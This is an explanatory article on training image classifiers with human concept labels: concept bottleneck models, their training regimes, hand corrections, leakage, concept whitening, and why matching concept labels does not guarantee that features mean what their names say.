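# Training networks on human concept labels: what it makes interpretable and why it does not guarantee robustness

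## Named features and the human labels behind them

An ordinary image classifier learns from pictures paired with the right answer, such as "black-billed cuckoo" for a photograph or "severe arthritis" for an X-ray. Concept supervision adds labels for properties that people have named in advance, such as "yellow beak" or "bone spur", and trains one of the network's inner layers to match them. This is meant to make the network interpretable. A doctor who wants to know why it graded a knee as severe can look at that layer and find high values for bone spurs and a narrow joint space. The best-known design is the concept bottleneck model, which Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) tested on bird identification and knee grading in *Concept Bottleneck Models*.

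### What a feature is, and why it usually has no name

A feature is any quantity that a network computes from its input, which is itself a long list of numbers. A bird photograph of 299 by 299 pixels, the size that Koh and colleagues used, holds 268,203 numbers, one per pixel for each of three colours. Each number means very little by itself, since nobody recognises a cuckoo by the redness of a single pixel. *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks* (2018) states that explanations in terms of single pixels tend to be noisy and can shift with changes to the image that are too small for anyone to see.

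A network processes the numbers in layers. Each unit in a layer takes a weighted sum of the numbers from the layer before, usually applies a simple non-linear function (turning negative results into zero, for example), and passes the result on. An intermediate layer is any layer between the input and the final answer, and its output is a new list of features. A training algorithm sets the weights by measuring how wrong the final answer is, adjusting every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeating this many thousands of times.

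That process involves no labels for beaks. The error depends only on the final answer, so any inner features that get the species right will do, whether or not people have words for them. For example, let h be the list of numbers that a layer outputs, and suppose the network's last step multiplies h by a matrix of weights W to get a score for each species. If the layer instead outputs Ah, where A is any invertible matrix, and the last step uses WA⁻¹, the scores are WA⁻¹Ah = Wh, the same as before. Even if one number in h tracked beak colour, the numbers in Ah may each track a blend of beak colour, background brightness and other things, and the species labels give training no reason to prefer the first arrangement. In real networks, non-linear functions and the training algorithm do favour some arrangements over others, and researchers sometimes find single units that respond to recognisable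 things, but the species labels don't require such units.

Inspecting a network after training is of limited help in finding named features. *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction* (2020) found that maps of where in an image a unit responds were not enough to identify what the unit stood for. Koh and colleagues trained a standard network on species alone, then fitted a linear probe, a weighted sum of the network's internal values that tries to predict a named attribute. The probe got about 9 percent of the attribute labels wrong, against 3 percent for networks trained on the attributes from the start. But a typical attribute is absent about nine times for each time it is present, so a probe that always answered "absent" would get only about 10 percent wrong. The F1 score is a fairer measure because it rewards finding the attributes that are present and penalises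 false alarms. It was 0.77 for the probe and 0.92 for the networks trained on attributes. The standard network therefore contains a good deal of information about wings and beaks, but less than the networks trained on attributes, and it has no identifiable unit for beak colour.

### Concepts and their labels

In this literature, a concept is a property of an input that people can name and recognise. Sinha and Zhang (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models*, add that a concept should recur across many examples and bear directly on the task. A concept annotation, or concept label, is a human record of whether, or how strongly, a concept is present in an example. It is separate from the label for the final answer. *Human-in-the-loop Extraction of Interpretable Concepts in Deep Learning Models* (2021) makes the same distinction and notes that one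 image can have several concept annotations, but its annotations are used to explain a network, not to train it.

The bird labels come from a public dataset of 11,788 photographs covering 200 species, with 312 yes-or-no attributes for each photograph describing features such as wing colour and beak shape. A single crowdworker, not a birding expert, supplied each annotation, and the workers disagreed with each other. For example, some marked a belly as red where others chose "rufous", a reddish brown. Koh and colleagues replaced the individual labels with a majority vote within each species, so if more than half of the crows in the data have black wings, every crow is labelled as having black wings. They then dropped any attribute that fewer than ten species had, which left 112.

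The vote removes a lot of noise, but it makes the label on each photograph describe the species rather than the individual bird. A female or juvenile with different plumage still gets the majority's label, as does a bird whose wings are out of view.

The knee labels are more careful but have their own oddities. They come from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a study of patients who have knee osteoarthritis or are at high risk of it, and cover 36,369 observations of 4,172 patients, each of one knee at one visit. The network's final output is the Kellgren-Lawrence grade, the standard scale radiologists use to rate severity. The concepts are clinical signs radiologists look for on X-rays, such as bone spurs, narrowing of the joint space and sclerosis (hardened bone), each recorded for a particular part of the joint. Koh and colleagues started with 18 signs but dropped eight that were absent from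 at least 95 percent of the training X-rays, because the network had too few positive cases to learn from.

Two radiologists read each X-ray for the grade and for joint space narrowing, with a procedure for settling certain disagreements. Only one read it for the remaining signs, such as bone spurs. If neither of a patient's knees ever reached grade 2 on the original scale, the radiologists did not assess those remaining signs, and the dataset used to train the network records them as zeros. These zeros are assumed, which is reasonable because healthy-looking knees probably do lack bone spurs.

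Radiologists use the signs to assign the grade, so those concepts come close to defining the answer, whereas wing colour and beak shape are only good evidence of a bird's species.

A collection of such labels can remain useful after the task it was made for. A knowledge base is a stored body of concepts with their labels, or with their relations to classes and to each other. After the majority vote, the bird data form a small knowledge base, a table with 200 rows for species, 112 columns for attributes, and a yes or no in each cell. A knowledge graph is a richer kind. *Improving deep learning with prior knowledge and cognitive models* (2024) defines it as containing entities, the relations between them and the rules that govern them.

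### Ante hoc, post hoc and ad hoc

Researchers divide interpretability methods into post hoc and ante hoc. Post hoc methods try to explain a network that has already been trained; the linear probe above is one. Ante hoc methods build human-understandable knowledge into the network during training. Sawada and Nakamura (2022) classify concept bottleneck models as ante hoc in *Concept Bottleneck Model with Additional Unsupervised Concepts*. Other writers, including Knab, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) in *What's in the Bottle?*, a survey of concept bottleneck models, use "interpretable by design" to mean much the same thing.

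Post hoc methods work on networks that already exist, but such a network may never have learned the concepts one hopes to find in it. Koh and colleagues add that even if a probe finds a combination of units that predicts a narrow joint space, it is still unclear how to change the network's activations to alter only that concept. This makes it hard to test whether the concept had any effect on the grade. In a concept bottleneck model, a user can run this test by overwriting the one number for joint space and recomputing the grade.

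"Ad hoc" is a descriptive label, not an established technical term. It means that the features are interpretable because someone fitted them to a list of concepts chosen for one task. The 112 bird attributes and the ten knee signs are useless for each other's tasks, and classifying mushrooms would require a new list. Neither list came from a general principle of what makes a feature interpretable. Birders and radiologists already thought in these terms, and the cut-offs of ten species and 95 percent were set to meet practical needs of training.

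*Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks* introduced a network that, unlike those trained on concept labels, can do without a concept list. Training holds its features to general requirements, such as being diverse and varying smoothly, and people then have to work out what each feature means. The design is still ante hoc, since these requirements are built in during training.

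The list of knee signs is far from arbitrary, because doctors grade the disease by those signs, but it applies only to knees.

### From attribute tables to the concept bottleneck

The idea is older than its current name. Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling (2009), in *Learning to Detect Unseen Object Classes by Between-Class Attribute Transfer*, wanted to recognise kinds of animal for which they had no training pictures. Their method, attribute-based classification, used a table that psychologists had compiled years earlier, recording how strongly people associate 85 attributes with 50 animals. The system first learns to detect the attributes from pictures of some of the animals. Given a picture of an unfamiliar animal, it estimates the attributes and finds the animal whose row in the table fits best. It can therefore recognise a zebra without having been trained on photographs of zebras, provided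 the table records that zebras have stripes. The dataset's download page, ISTA's *A dataset for Attribute Based Classification* (2009), lists 30,475 images. The human knowledge in the dataset amounts to only 85 numbers per animal and, like the bird labels after the vote, describes classes rather than individual pictures.

In *Attribute and Simile Classifiers for Face Verification*, Kumar, Berg and colleagues (2009) used named attributes to decide whether two photographs show the same person. Their system computed low-level features of each photograph, such as edge strengths and colour values, and fed them to 65 separate classifiers for attributes like "mustache", "eyeglasses" and "round jaw". It then compared the two photographs' lists of 65 scores. Online workers supplied the labels, and the researchers kept a label only when three workers agreed on it. The classifiers varied widely in accuracy.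 They were right 95.5 percent of the time about whether a photograph was in colour but only 64.5 percent of the time about wavy hair. The system still made about 24 percent fewer errors on a standard test than the best earlier method.

Kumar and colleagues also suspected that much of what identifies a face has no concise description. So they built a second system that needed no attribute labels. Its features recorded how closely parts of a face resembled those of 60 reference people. This system cut the error rate by about 26 percent, slightly more than the system with named features did. Combining the two cut it by about 32 percent, so the unnamed features added information that the named ones had missed.

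Neural networks trained end to end, from pixels to answer, soon became more accurate than both lines of work. Attribute layers remained in use mainly for problems with few or no training examples per class, and researchers in the field were left with the impression that named features reduced accuracy. Koh and colleagues challenged that impression in 2020 with a simple method. They took an existing network, resized one of its layers to have one unit per concept, and added a term to the training objective that penalises each unit for departing from its concept label. The part of the network before that layer is the encoder g, which turns an input x into predicted concept values ĉ. The part after it is the predictor f, which computes the answer y from ĉ alone. On the knee task, the best of these models was slightly more accurate than the standard network, and on the bird task, the best one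 was slightly less accurate.

The recipe also differs from traditional feature engineering, in which programmers write the formula for each feature. Here people supply the feature's name and examples, and the network learns the formula during training.

Interest in concept bottleneck models took a few years to build. The survey by Knab and colleagues includes two papers on them from 2020, two from 2021, six from 2022, eleven from 2023, 33 from 2024 and 50 from 2025. The survey did not cover everything published, so the exact growth rate is uncertain, but a rise from two to 50 is unlikely to result only from how the papers were selected. More than 80 percent of the papers deal only with images, so what researchers know about concept supervision is mostly about images.

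### Two meanings of "robust"

People who hope that named features will make networks more reliable often say "robust", and the word covers two different properties.

Adversarial robustness is the stability of a model's output under small input changes chosen to alter that output. A spammer tests a mail filter's adversarial robustness by writing "l0an" with a zero, which people can still read easily but which might fool the filter.

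Robustness to distribution shift is accuracy that holds when the data differ systematically from the training data. For example, a voice assistant trained on recordings of adults may become less accurate in a house with small children, even though nobody is trying to trick it and the difference between the voices is large and obvious. A system can be robust to deliberate tricks but not to distribution shift, or the reverse. A spam filter that catches every "l0an" may still miss spam in a language that was absent from its training data.

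Critics of concept supervision make three claims:

1. Training on concept labels cannot guarantee robust features, in either sense of the word. Sinha and Zhang list fragility to small input changes among the main limitations of models trained this way.
2. Naming a feature does not explain how the network extracts it from the input. Knab and colleagues describe the models' reasoning as transparent at the level of concepts, even where the feature extraction underneath remains complex.
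3. The labels are often missing. Early work assumed datasets with full concept annotations, and according to Knab and colleagues that assumption rarely holds in practice.

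## How concept labels train a network

A concept bottleneck model computes its answer in two steps, ŷ = f(g(x)). The encoder g turns the input x into ĉ, a list of k numbers, one per named concept. The predictor f then computes the answer ŷ from ĉ alone. Hats mark the model's predictions, and c and y are the corresponding human labels.

Training therefore needs examples in threes: an input, its concept labels and its answer. After training, the model needs only the input.

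### The loss, worked through once

Training reduces a measure of error called the loss. The joint loss for one example is

L = L_Y + λ L_C

L_Y measures how far the predicted answer ŷ is from the true answer y. L_C measures how far each of the k predicted concept values is from its label and adds up the results. The designer chooses λ (lambda), a positive number that sets how much a concept error counts relative to an error in the answer. For yes-or-no labels, the usual measure is cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the correct label. It is zero when that probability is 1 and grows without limit as the probability approaches 0. For graded quantities such as knee severity, Koh and colleagues used the squared difference instead.

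Suppose a model uses two concepts to answer a yes-or-no question. Both concepts are present and the correct answer is "yes", so all three labels are 1. The encoder outputs ĉ₁ = 0.9 for the first concept and ĉ₂ = 0.4 for the second. The predictor then computes a raw score, or logit, of z = 3ĉ₁ + 2ĉ₂ − 4 = 2.7 + 0.8 − 4 = −0.5. The logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts this logit into a probability of 0.378 for "yes", so the model wrongly favours "no".

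The answer loss is −ln 0.378 = 0.974. The concept loss is −ln 0.9 − ln 0.4 = 0.105 + 0.916 = 1.022, nearly all of it from the second concept. With λ = 0.5, the total is 0.974 + 0.511 = 1.485.

### Three ways to train the two parts

Independent training fits the encoder and the predictor separately and connects them only afterward. The encoder learns to predict concept labels from images, with no training signal from the final answer, and the predictor learns to predict answers from the true concept labels. In the example above, the predictor would train on the values 1 and 1, for which it gives a probability of 0.731, but would receive 0.9 and 0.4 in use. According to *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025), this regime keeps the concepts closest to their human meaning, but the mismatch between clean labels in training and noisy predictions in use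 tends to reduce accuracy.

Sequential training removes the mismatch by training the encoder first, in the same way, and then training the predictor on the encoder's outputs. The encoder still learns nothing from the answer, but the predictor can adapt to the encoder's typical outputs. For example, if the encoder often gives 0.4 when the second concept is present, the predictor can learn to treat 0.4 as fairly good evidence for that concept.

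Joint training fits both parts at once on the full loss L, so mistakes in the final answer also change the encoder. In the example, raising ĉ₂ slightly above 0.4 reduces the answer loss and the weighted concept loss at almost the same rate, about 1.25 per unit, so about half of the pressure on the second concept comes from the answer. Here both losses push ĉ₂ toward its label, but they can conflict. Suppose the second concept is absent, so its label is 0, while the true answer is still 1. The concept loss now pushes ĉ₂ down with a strength of about 0.83, but the answer loss still pushes it up with a strength of about 1.25, so this example moves ĉ₂ away from its label. If λ were 1, the downward push would double to about 1.67, and ĉ₂ would move toward its label.

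Koh and colleagues point out that sequential training corresponds to letting λ grow without limit, and that letting λ shrink to zero gives a standard network, which ignores the concept labels.

### The bird and knee experiments

Koh and colleagues compared the three regimes on the bird photographs and knee X-rays, using 112 attributes for the birds and ten signs for the knees. The ten signs are bone spurs and sclerosis, each at four places in the joint, and narrowing of the joint space on the inner and outer sides. They left out eight rarer signs because including them had made the predicted grade less accurate.

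The knee labels needed further cleaning. Some signs had fractional scores that recorded change in one patient over time, which no single X-ray can show, so the researchers dropped the fractions. The zeros assumed for healthy-looking knees made most knees in the two lowest severity grades impossible to tell apart by their signs, so the researchers merged those grades, leaving a scale from 0 to 3. Finally, they rescaled the scores for every sign to the same spread.

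Both encoders started from image networks already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The knee predictor was a small three-layer network. The bird predictor was a single linear layer, so each attribute raises or lowers a species' score according to a fixed weight that anyone can inspect.

| Model | Knee grade error | Bird species error | Knee concept error | Bird concept error |
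|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% | 0.529 | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% | 0.527 | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% | 0.543 | 3.1% |
| Standard network | 0.441 | 17.5% | 0.680 (probe) | 9.3% (probe) |
| Multitask network | 0.425 | 16.2% | – | – |

The knee errors are root mean square errors, roughly the typical size of a miss. For the grade the unit is one step on the 0-to-3 scale, and for the concepts it is one standard deviation of the sign. All the figures come from held-out test data of the same kind as the training data. (In a separate test with swapped backgrounds, every model got many more birds wrong, the bottleneck models fewer than the standard one.)

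The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy in grading knees. Its advantage of 0.023 of a grade over the standard network is too small to matter to a doctor, and the independent model's lead means little because its results varied so much between training runs. The sequential model's data efficiency is more interesting, since it needed only about a quarter of the training data to match the standard network.

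Koh and colleagues offer a partial explanation from a much simpler case, in which every relationship is linear and the concepts carry everything the input has to offer about the answer. Let d be the number of input values, k the number of concepts, and σ_C² and σ_Y² the amounts of random noise in the concepts and the answer. With a great deal of training data, the avoidable error of an independently trained bottleneck model, as a fraction of the standard model's, is at most

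((k/d) σ_Y² + σ_C²) / (σ_Y² + σ_C²)

With 10 concepts, 1,000 input values and concepts a tenth as noisy as the answer, the limit is 0.1, so the bottleneck model has at most a tenth of the avoidable error. If the concepts are as noisy as the answer, the limit rises to about 0.5. Real X-ray networks are far from linear, so the formula suggests when concept labels should help, but not by how much.

The bottleneck made bird classification less accurate. The independent and sequential models misidentified the species in about 24 percent of photographs, against 17.5 percent for the standard network. Joint training closed roughly two-thirds of that gap. It also made slightly fewer concept errors than the other two methods, mislabeling 3.1 percent of the 112 attributes, or between three and four per photograph. The mismatch that should handicap independent training made no visible difference here,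 since the sequential model did no better.

These joint results used a λ of 1 for knees and 0.01 for birds. Koh and colleagues picked the value with the best task accuracy among those that kept concept accuracy high. The two values are not comparable because the tasks use different loss functions and different numbers of concepts.

The multitask network in the last row also trains on the concept labels, but it predicts the concepts as a side task and does not use those predictions to produce its answer. It was the most accurate model on birds. Concept labels can therefore improve a network without a bottleneck, so accuracy alone does not justify using one. In a multitask network, however, overwriting the predicted value for "yellow beak" does not change the predicted species.

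### Correcting a concept by hand

In a bottleneck model, the same edit changes the answer. An intervention replaces one or more predicted concept values with corrected ones and reruns the predictor without changing the encoder. In the worked example, a person sees that the second concept is present and sets ĉ₂ to 1. The logit becomes 2.7 + 2 − 4 = 0.7, and the probability of the correct answer rises from 0.378 to 0.668, which changes the prediction from "no" to "yes".

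Koh and colleagues measured the benefit by simulation, taking the corrections from the datasets' own labels. For knees, they corrected the signs in a fixed order, starting with the one that had helped most on a separate set of X-rays. Correcting two of the ten signs cut the error in the grade from more than 0.4 to about 0.3. A radiologist working with the model might therefore do better than either alone, but Koh and colleagues say that showing this would take careful studies with people.

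Correcting concepts was harder in the sequential and joint bird models, because the predictor receives the encoder's logits rather than probabilities, so a concept cannot simply be set to 1. The researchers instead set each logit to a high or low value, the 95th or 5th percentile of that concept's logits in the training data. They corrected related attributes together, since a person who looks at a wing will report its colour rather than answer a separate question about each possible colour. Accuracy improved substantially, but only after the researchers had corrected several groups of attributes, which they chose in random order.

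The paper acknowledges that the bird result is also optimistic. The corrections came from the species-level table, so they described the species and contained none of the mistakes a person would make when looking at one photograph.

How well corrections work depends on how the model learned. On the knee task, the independent model did slightly worse than the other two without corrections, but better than both once all ten signs were corrected. That makes sense because its predictor had trained on true labels, which are what the corrections supply. Koh and colleagues also trained a joint knee model with λ = 0.01, which gave concept errors very little weight. Replacing that model's predicted concepts with the true ones made its grade predictions slightly less accurate. Its predictor had learned to use numbers that corresponded poorly to the signs they were named after.

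For reasons that remain unexplained, replacing the three-layer knee predictor with a linear one made corrections less helpful, even though accuracy before any correction stayed about the same. So a hospital couldn't judge how useful corrections will be from task accuracy or concept accuracy, and would have to test corrections directly.

An intervention also changes only a number inside the model. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling, which tends to accompany arthritis without causing it. Correcting the model's value for swelling can improve the predicted grade, though making a patient's knee swell would not give them arthritis.

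The same procedure helps locate a mistake. A doctor who disagrees with a grade can first check the ten values for one that does not match the X-ray. If correcting it fixes the grade, the error came from the encoder. If every sign is right and the grade is still wrong, the error is in the predictor, in the answer's own label, or in a list of signs that leaves out something relevant. In the worked example, correcting both concepts gives 0.731 for the right answer, so the mistake came from the encoder.

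### Hard, soft and sampled values

The encoder outputs a probability for each yes-or-no concept, and designers have to choose how to pass it to the predictor. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) compares three options. A soft value is the probability itself. A hard value is the probability rounded to 0 or 1 at a threshold of 0.5. Sampling draws many sets of zeros and ones according to the probabilities, runs the predictor on each set and averages the predictions.

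The choice can matter a good deal near the cut-off. In the worked example, the soft values 0.9 and 0.4 gave a probability of 0.378. Rounding them to 1 and 0 lowers the logit to −1 and the probability to 0.269. Averaging over all four combinations of zeros and ones, which sampling approximates, gives 0.414.

Hard values are easier to interpret because a concept is either present or absent, and a user's correction has the same form as the values the predictor normally receives. But the predictor can no longer distinguish a predicted probability of 0.9 from one of 0.55. *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) attributes the lower accuracy of hard models to two causes. The concept list may leave out information the answer depends on, and a standard encoder predicts each concept separately, so it can assign a substantial probability to an animal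 having both fur and scales.

To address the second problem, they predict the concepts one after another, each from the image and the concepts already predicted. After predicting fur, the model can give scales a very low probability. Correcting one concept can then change the others too, but the sampling procedure is more complicated. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) describes how Vandenhirtz and colleagues replaced this slow sequential prediction in 2024 with a single probability distribution over all the concepts.

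### Extra units and side channels

An incomplete concept list needs a different remedy, and the obvious one is to give the predictor more information. Sawada and Nakamura added unlabelled units alongside the 112 labelled ones. Training still ties the labelled units to their concepts, but the unlabelled units can encode whatever helps predict the answer, subject to general requirements such as having only some of them active at once. With 144 extra units, the error on bird species fell to 17.7 percent, almost the same as Koh and colleagues' standard network. With 16 extra units, it was 18.3 percent.

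The extra units may not explain all of the improvement. Sawada and Nakamura also let the weight on each concept vary from image to image, whereas the original bird model had fixed weights. A version of their network with no concept labels had an error rate of 19.1 percent, slightly better than the joint bottleneck model.

Havasi and colleagues' solution is to add a side channel, a small set of yes-or-no units that the model learns for itself. The user can choose whether to use it for each prediction. When it isn't used, a small helper network estimates the units' likely values from the named concepts alone, so the image affects the prediction only through those concepts. Comparing the model's performance with and without the side channel also gives an estimate of how much the concept list is missing.

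Koh and colleagues warned in 2020 that any second route from image to answer interferes with corrections, because information about a corrected concept can still arrive by that route. In *Concept Embedding Models*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022) found this problem in models with unlabelled units in the bottleneck. These models were accurate without corrections, but correcting their concepts had little effect on accuracy.

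### Two vectors for each concept

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues proposed adding capacity within each concept by representing it with a vector, a short list of numbers, instead of the single number used in the original design. For "white wings", their model computes two vectors from the image, one for white wings and one for wings that are not white, along with the probability p that the wings are white. It then passes on a blend, p times the first vector plus (1 − p) times the second. If p is 0.1, the blend is mostly the "not white" vector. A user who sees that the wings are white can set p to 1, and the model then passes on only the "white" vector.

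The training loss has the same form as the joint loss above. During training, the model also replaces p with the true label at random, a quarter of the time in the main experiments, so that the predictor learns to use corrections. Corrections helped noticeably less without this step.

The embedding model matched or beat networks trained without concept labels on accuracy and responded well to corrections. It also withstood a few wrong corrections better than models with one number per concept. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues suggest that even the "wrong" vector carries information useful for the answer. This helps accuracy, but a user who reads only the probabilities sees a small part of what reaches the predictor. In one bird experiment with 28 concepts and 16 numbers per vector, the bottleneck held 448 numbers. *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*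 (2026) treats the two designs as separate architectures because one has a number between 0 and 1 for each concept in the middle and the other has a vector space.

### Concept whitening

*Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition* (Chen, Bei and Rudin, 2020) describes a method that doesn't use a bottleneck. A layer can arrange the same information in many ways, and the method picks one in which some of the axes line up with named concepts.

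Concept whitening first transforms a layer's outputs so that each has an average of zero and a variance of one, and no two are correlated. It then rotates them, which leaves them whitened. The rotation is chosen to maximize the average value of airplane pictures on the first axis, bed pictures on the second, and so on. A layer's output z becomes QᵀW(z − μ), where μ is the average, W does the whitening and Q is the rotation. Training alternates between ordinary updates for the main task and updates of Q, which occur after every 20 batches of images.

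The pictures that define the concepts can come from a separate collection, so the training images for the main task need no concept labels. Chen and colleagues trained networks to recognise types of scene and took their concepts from cropped photographs of everyday objects. Accuracy barely changed, going from 54.5 to 53.9 percent in one network and from 54.7 to 54.9 percent in a larger one.

Accuracy holds up partly because the method constrains the network so little. Each of those runs aligned only three axes with concepts, and the other axes still carried unnamed information to the answer. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues left concept whitening out of their comparison because it offers no clear way to correct a concept.

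Chen and colleagues also applied the method at different depths of the same network. In a layer near the end, the pictures with the highest values on the "airplane" axis showed airplanes. At the second layer, they generally showed something white or grey against a blue background. Chen and colleagues regard this as a discovery about how the network builds up the concept. It also means that an axis trained to match the label "airplane" can respond mostly to the sky.

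## What a concept label fixes and what it leaves open

A network can match a concept label without detecting the concept. Chen and colleagues' early-layer "airplane" axis is one example. The argument that this can happen in any network trained on concept labels has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The concept loss depends only on the encoder's outputs for the labelled training inputs.
2. Several patterns in those inputs can predict a concept label about equally well.
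3. A label records whether the concept is present and holds no information about which pattern the encoder should use.
4. So a low concept loss does not show that a feature means what its name says.

A network with a low concept loss may have learned exactly what its designers wanted, but the loss alone is not enough to show that it did.

### A beak detector that responds to water

Suppose a training set has 1,000 bird photographs, half of them labelled "yellow beak", and most of the yellow-beaked birds happen to be water birds.

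| | Water in the background | No water |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow beak | 490 | 10 |
| No yellow beak | 10 | 490 |

Beak colour and background match in 980 of the 1,000 images, so an encoder that outputs "yellow beak" whenever there is water has a concept accuracy of 98 percent. That would look excellent, since Koh and colleagues' bird encoders averaged about 97 percent. Testing the encoder on new photographs from the same places would give about 98 percent again. Held-out data can reveal that a network has memorised its training images, but if they contain the same coincidence, they can't reveal that it is using the background instead of the beak.

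In a new set of 1,000 photographs with 250 in each cell of the table, beak and background would agree only 500 times. The water encoder's accuracy would fall to 50 percent, the same as a coin toss, while an encoder that responds to beaks would do as well as before. The water encoder's training loss is lowest when it outputs 0.98 for water and 0.02 for no water, which gives an average cross-entropy of 0.098. On the new images, the same outputs would give 1.97, which is worse than the 0.69 from an encoder that always outputs 0.5.

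The training loss slightly favours the beak encoder, because a perfect one would have a loss near zero. But this preference comes entirely from 20 images and can easily disappear. A large network can respond to water and memorise the 20 exceptions, which also brings its training loss to zero. Mistaken labels can also remove the preference. If 20 of the birds are juveniles that carry their species' label although their beaks have not yet turned yellow, the encoder that responds to beaks also matches only 98 percent of the labels.

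### How well the premises hold up

That the loss depends only on the training inputs follows from its definition. With n labelled images and k concepts,

L_C(g) = Σᵢ Σⱼ ℓ(gⱼ(xᵢ), cᵢⱼ)

where xᵢ is the i-th image, cᵢⱼ is its label for concept j, and ℓ is the measure of error. Two encoders with the same outputs on those n images have the same loss, whatever they output on every other image in the world.

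Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, make a similar point about interpretability as a whole. They call a model interpretable to a user if translating the model's answer into human terms always gives the same result as translating the input into human terms and having the user work out the answer. Agreement on training samples does not guarantee agreement on unseen ones, and a guarantee would require checking every possible input. Even for 10-by-10 images in pure black and white, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possibilities, about 10³⁰.

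Barbiero and colleagues prove that the check becomes shorter if a small set of concepts contains all the information in the input that matters for the answer, and if the translation of each concept is sound. A sound translation applies to the same objects as the original, so "red" may become "rubrum" but not "unum" (Latin for "one"). This result helps with the predictor, which takes only concepts as its input, but it leaves the question about the encoder open, because a sound translation already requires the unit named "yellow beak" to pick out the yellow-beaked birds. They write that designers in practice look for sound translations by bringing the model's concept outputs close to a human reference, which is what the concept loss does.

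Whether several patterns fit the labels equally well depends on the dataset. The bird data are an extreme case because the majority vote gave all birds of a species the same 112 labels, so any reliable way of recognising the species is enough to get every label right. An encoder could identify a crow by its outline and then output "black wings" and the other 111 values as if from a table. This is less of a problem for the knee labels, since radiologists assessed most of the signs on individual X-rays. But zeros were assumed for healthy-looking knees, and an encoder could get those right just by detecting a generally healthy look.

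The premise about what a label records is hard to dispute for yes-or-no labels. A richer label, such as an outline of the beak, would rule out more encoders, but the loss above has no term that uses one.

### When the data single out the intended concepts

Statisticians call a quantity identifiable when the data and the assumed class of models allow only one value for it. In concept supervision, concepts are identifiable if every model in the class that fits the data perfectly has the intended concepts, apart from harmless differences such as their order. If they aren't identifiable, more data of the same kind won't help.

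This requires a definition of "intended". Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023), in *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, imagine a person with a set of knobs, each of which changes one property of the world, and a display of the model's concept values. The person turns a knob, watches which value moves, and gives that value the knob's name. The model's concepts are aligned with the person's if names transfer in this way without changing their meaning. Formally, each concept value Mⱼ must have the form

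Mⱼ = μⱼ(G_π(j), Nⱼ)

where G_π(j) is the one property that π, the matching, assigns to value j, Nⱼ is random noise, and μⱼ is a function. Every property on the person's list must have at least one value that matches it. Two further conditions apply:

- While G_π(j) stays fixed, Mⱼ does not change, even if someone forcibly changes every other property.
- On average over the noise, raising G_π(j) always moves Mⱼ in the same direction.

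The water encoder fails this test because its "yellow beak" value doesn't change when the beak changes colour, but turns on when the field behind the bird is flooded. The condition about direction rules out a different fault. A value could depend only on the size of a bone spur, yet be 1 for small spurs, 3 for medium ones and 2 for large ones. A doctor who saw that value rise could not tell whether the spur had grown.

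Marconato and colleagues explain that two properties can be correlated and still be changed separately if the correlation comes from a common cause, such as where people collected the data. For example, black beaks may often appear with lakes in bird photographs, but deliberately changing a beak's color does not change the background. They consider concept accuracy insufficient because it covers only the combinations of properties in the data, whereas alignment concerns what happens when someone changes one property at a time. Their main example is leakage, in which a concept value carries information beyond its concept. They suggest measuring how much each concept value changes when other properties change, which is easy with computer-drawn shapes but harder with photographs of wild birds.

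They also loosen the definition in two cases. If several units together represent one property, such as wing colour, information may mix within that group as long as it doesn't cross into other groups and a person can still follow the changes. If one property causes another, as heating metal changes its colour, the value for colour should change with the temperature, so it is not always a fault when one concept's value changes with another's.

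Alignment is always with a particular person's vocabulary, so the same unit could not have been aligned with all the crowdworkers who split over "red" and "rufous". Alignment doesn't have to be perfect, since people communicate well enough with slightly different meanings. Marconato and colleagues give the example of a model that explains whether apples are ripe, which needs to get "red" right but can treat "blue" differently with little effect.

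### Shortcuts in the encoder and the predictor

In *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, Bortolotti, Morettin and colleagues (2025) study when training achieves alignment. They assume that a set of true concepts generates each input, and they describe a model with two maps. The map α takes the true concepts to the model's concept values, averaged over all the inputs those concepts generate. The map β takes concept values to an answer. A model has the intended semantics if α does no more than reorder the concepts and reversibly rename their values, and β undoes those changes before applying the correct rule. A joint reasoning shortcut is a model that fits the training data perfectly but lacks the intended semantics.

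The main example is to determine whether the sum of two handwritten digits is odd. Suppose every training pair is (even, even), (odd, odd) or (odd, even). A model can reduce each digit to 0 if it is even and 1 if it is odd, then subtract the second number from the first. This gives the correct answers for the three kinds of pair, which are 0, 0 and 1. But the model doesn't distinguish a 3 from a 7, and it has learned subtraction instead of addition, so it outputs −1 instead of 1 for an (even, odd) pair.

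A learned predictor allows far more shortcuts than a fixed one. For digits from 0 to 4, Bortolotti and colleagues report 64 shortcuts if the designer supplies the correct rule and about 100,000 if the model has to learn the rule, as a concept bottleneck model does.

They also prove a positive result. If a task has no deterministic shortcuts, meaning none in which each set of true concepts always leads to the same concept values and each set of values to the same answer, then every model that fits the data optimally has the intended semantics. The proof makes three assumptions:

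- The input always reveals the true concepts.
- The true concepts always settle the answer.
- The predictor is "peaked". If two sets of concept values lead to different answers, splitting the probability between them makes the predictor less confident than it is for the more clear-cut of the two.

Real datasets don't always meet these assumptions. If a bird's wings are out of view, the image doesn't show their colour. The signs also didn't distinguish the two lowest knee grades before Koh and colleagues merged them. Ordinary concept bottleneck models don't always satisfy the condition on the predictor either, but Bortolotti and colleagues prove that they do in a special case where every set of concept values strongly favours one answer.

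Concept labels can eliminate the encoder's shortcuts if they cover every concept for every possible combination of concept values. With 112 yes-or-no concepts there are 2¹¹² combinations, about 5 × 10³³, and the bird data contain at most 200 of them, one per species.

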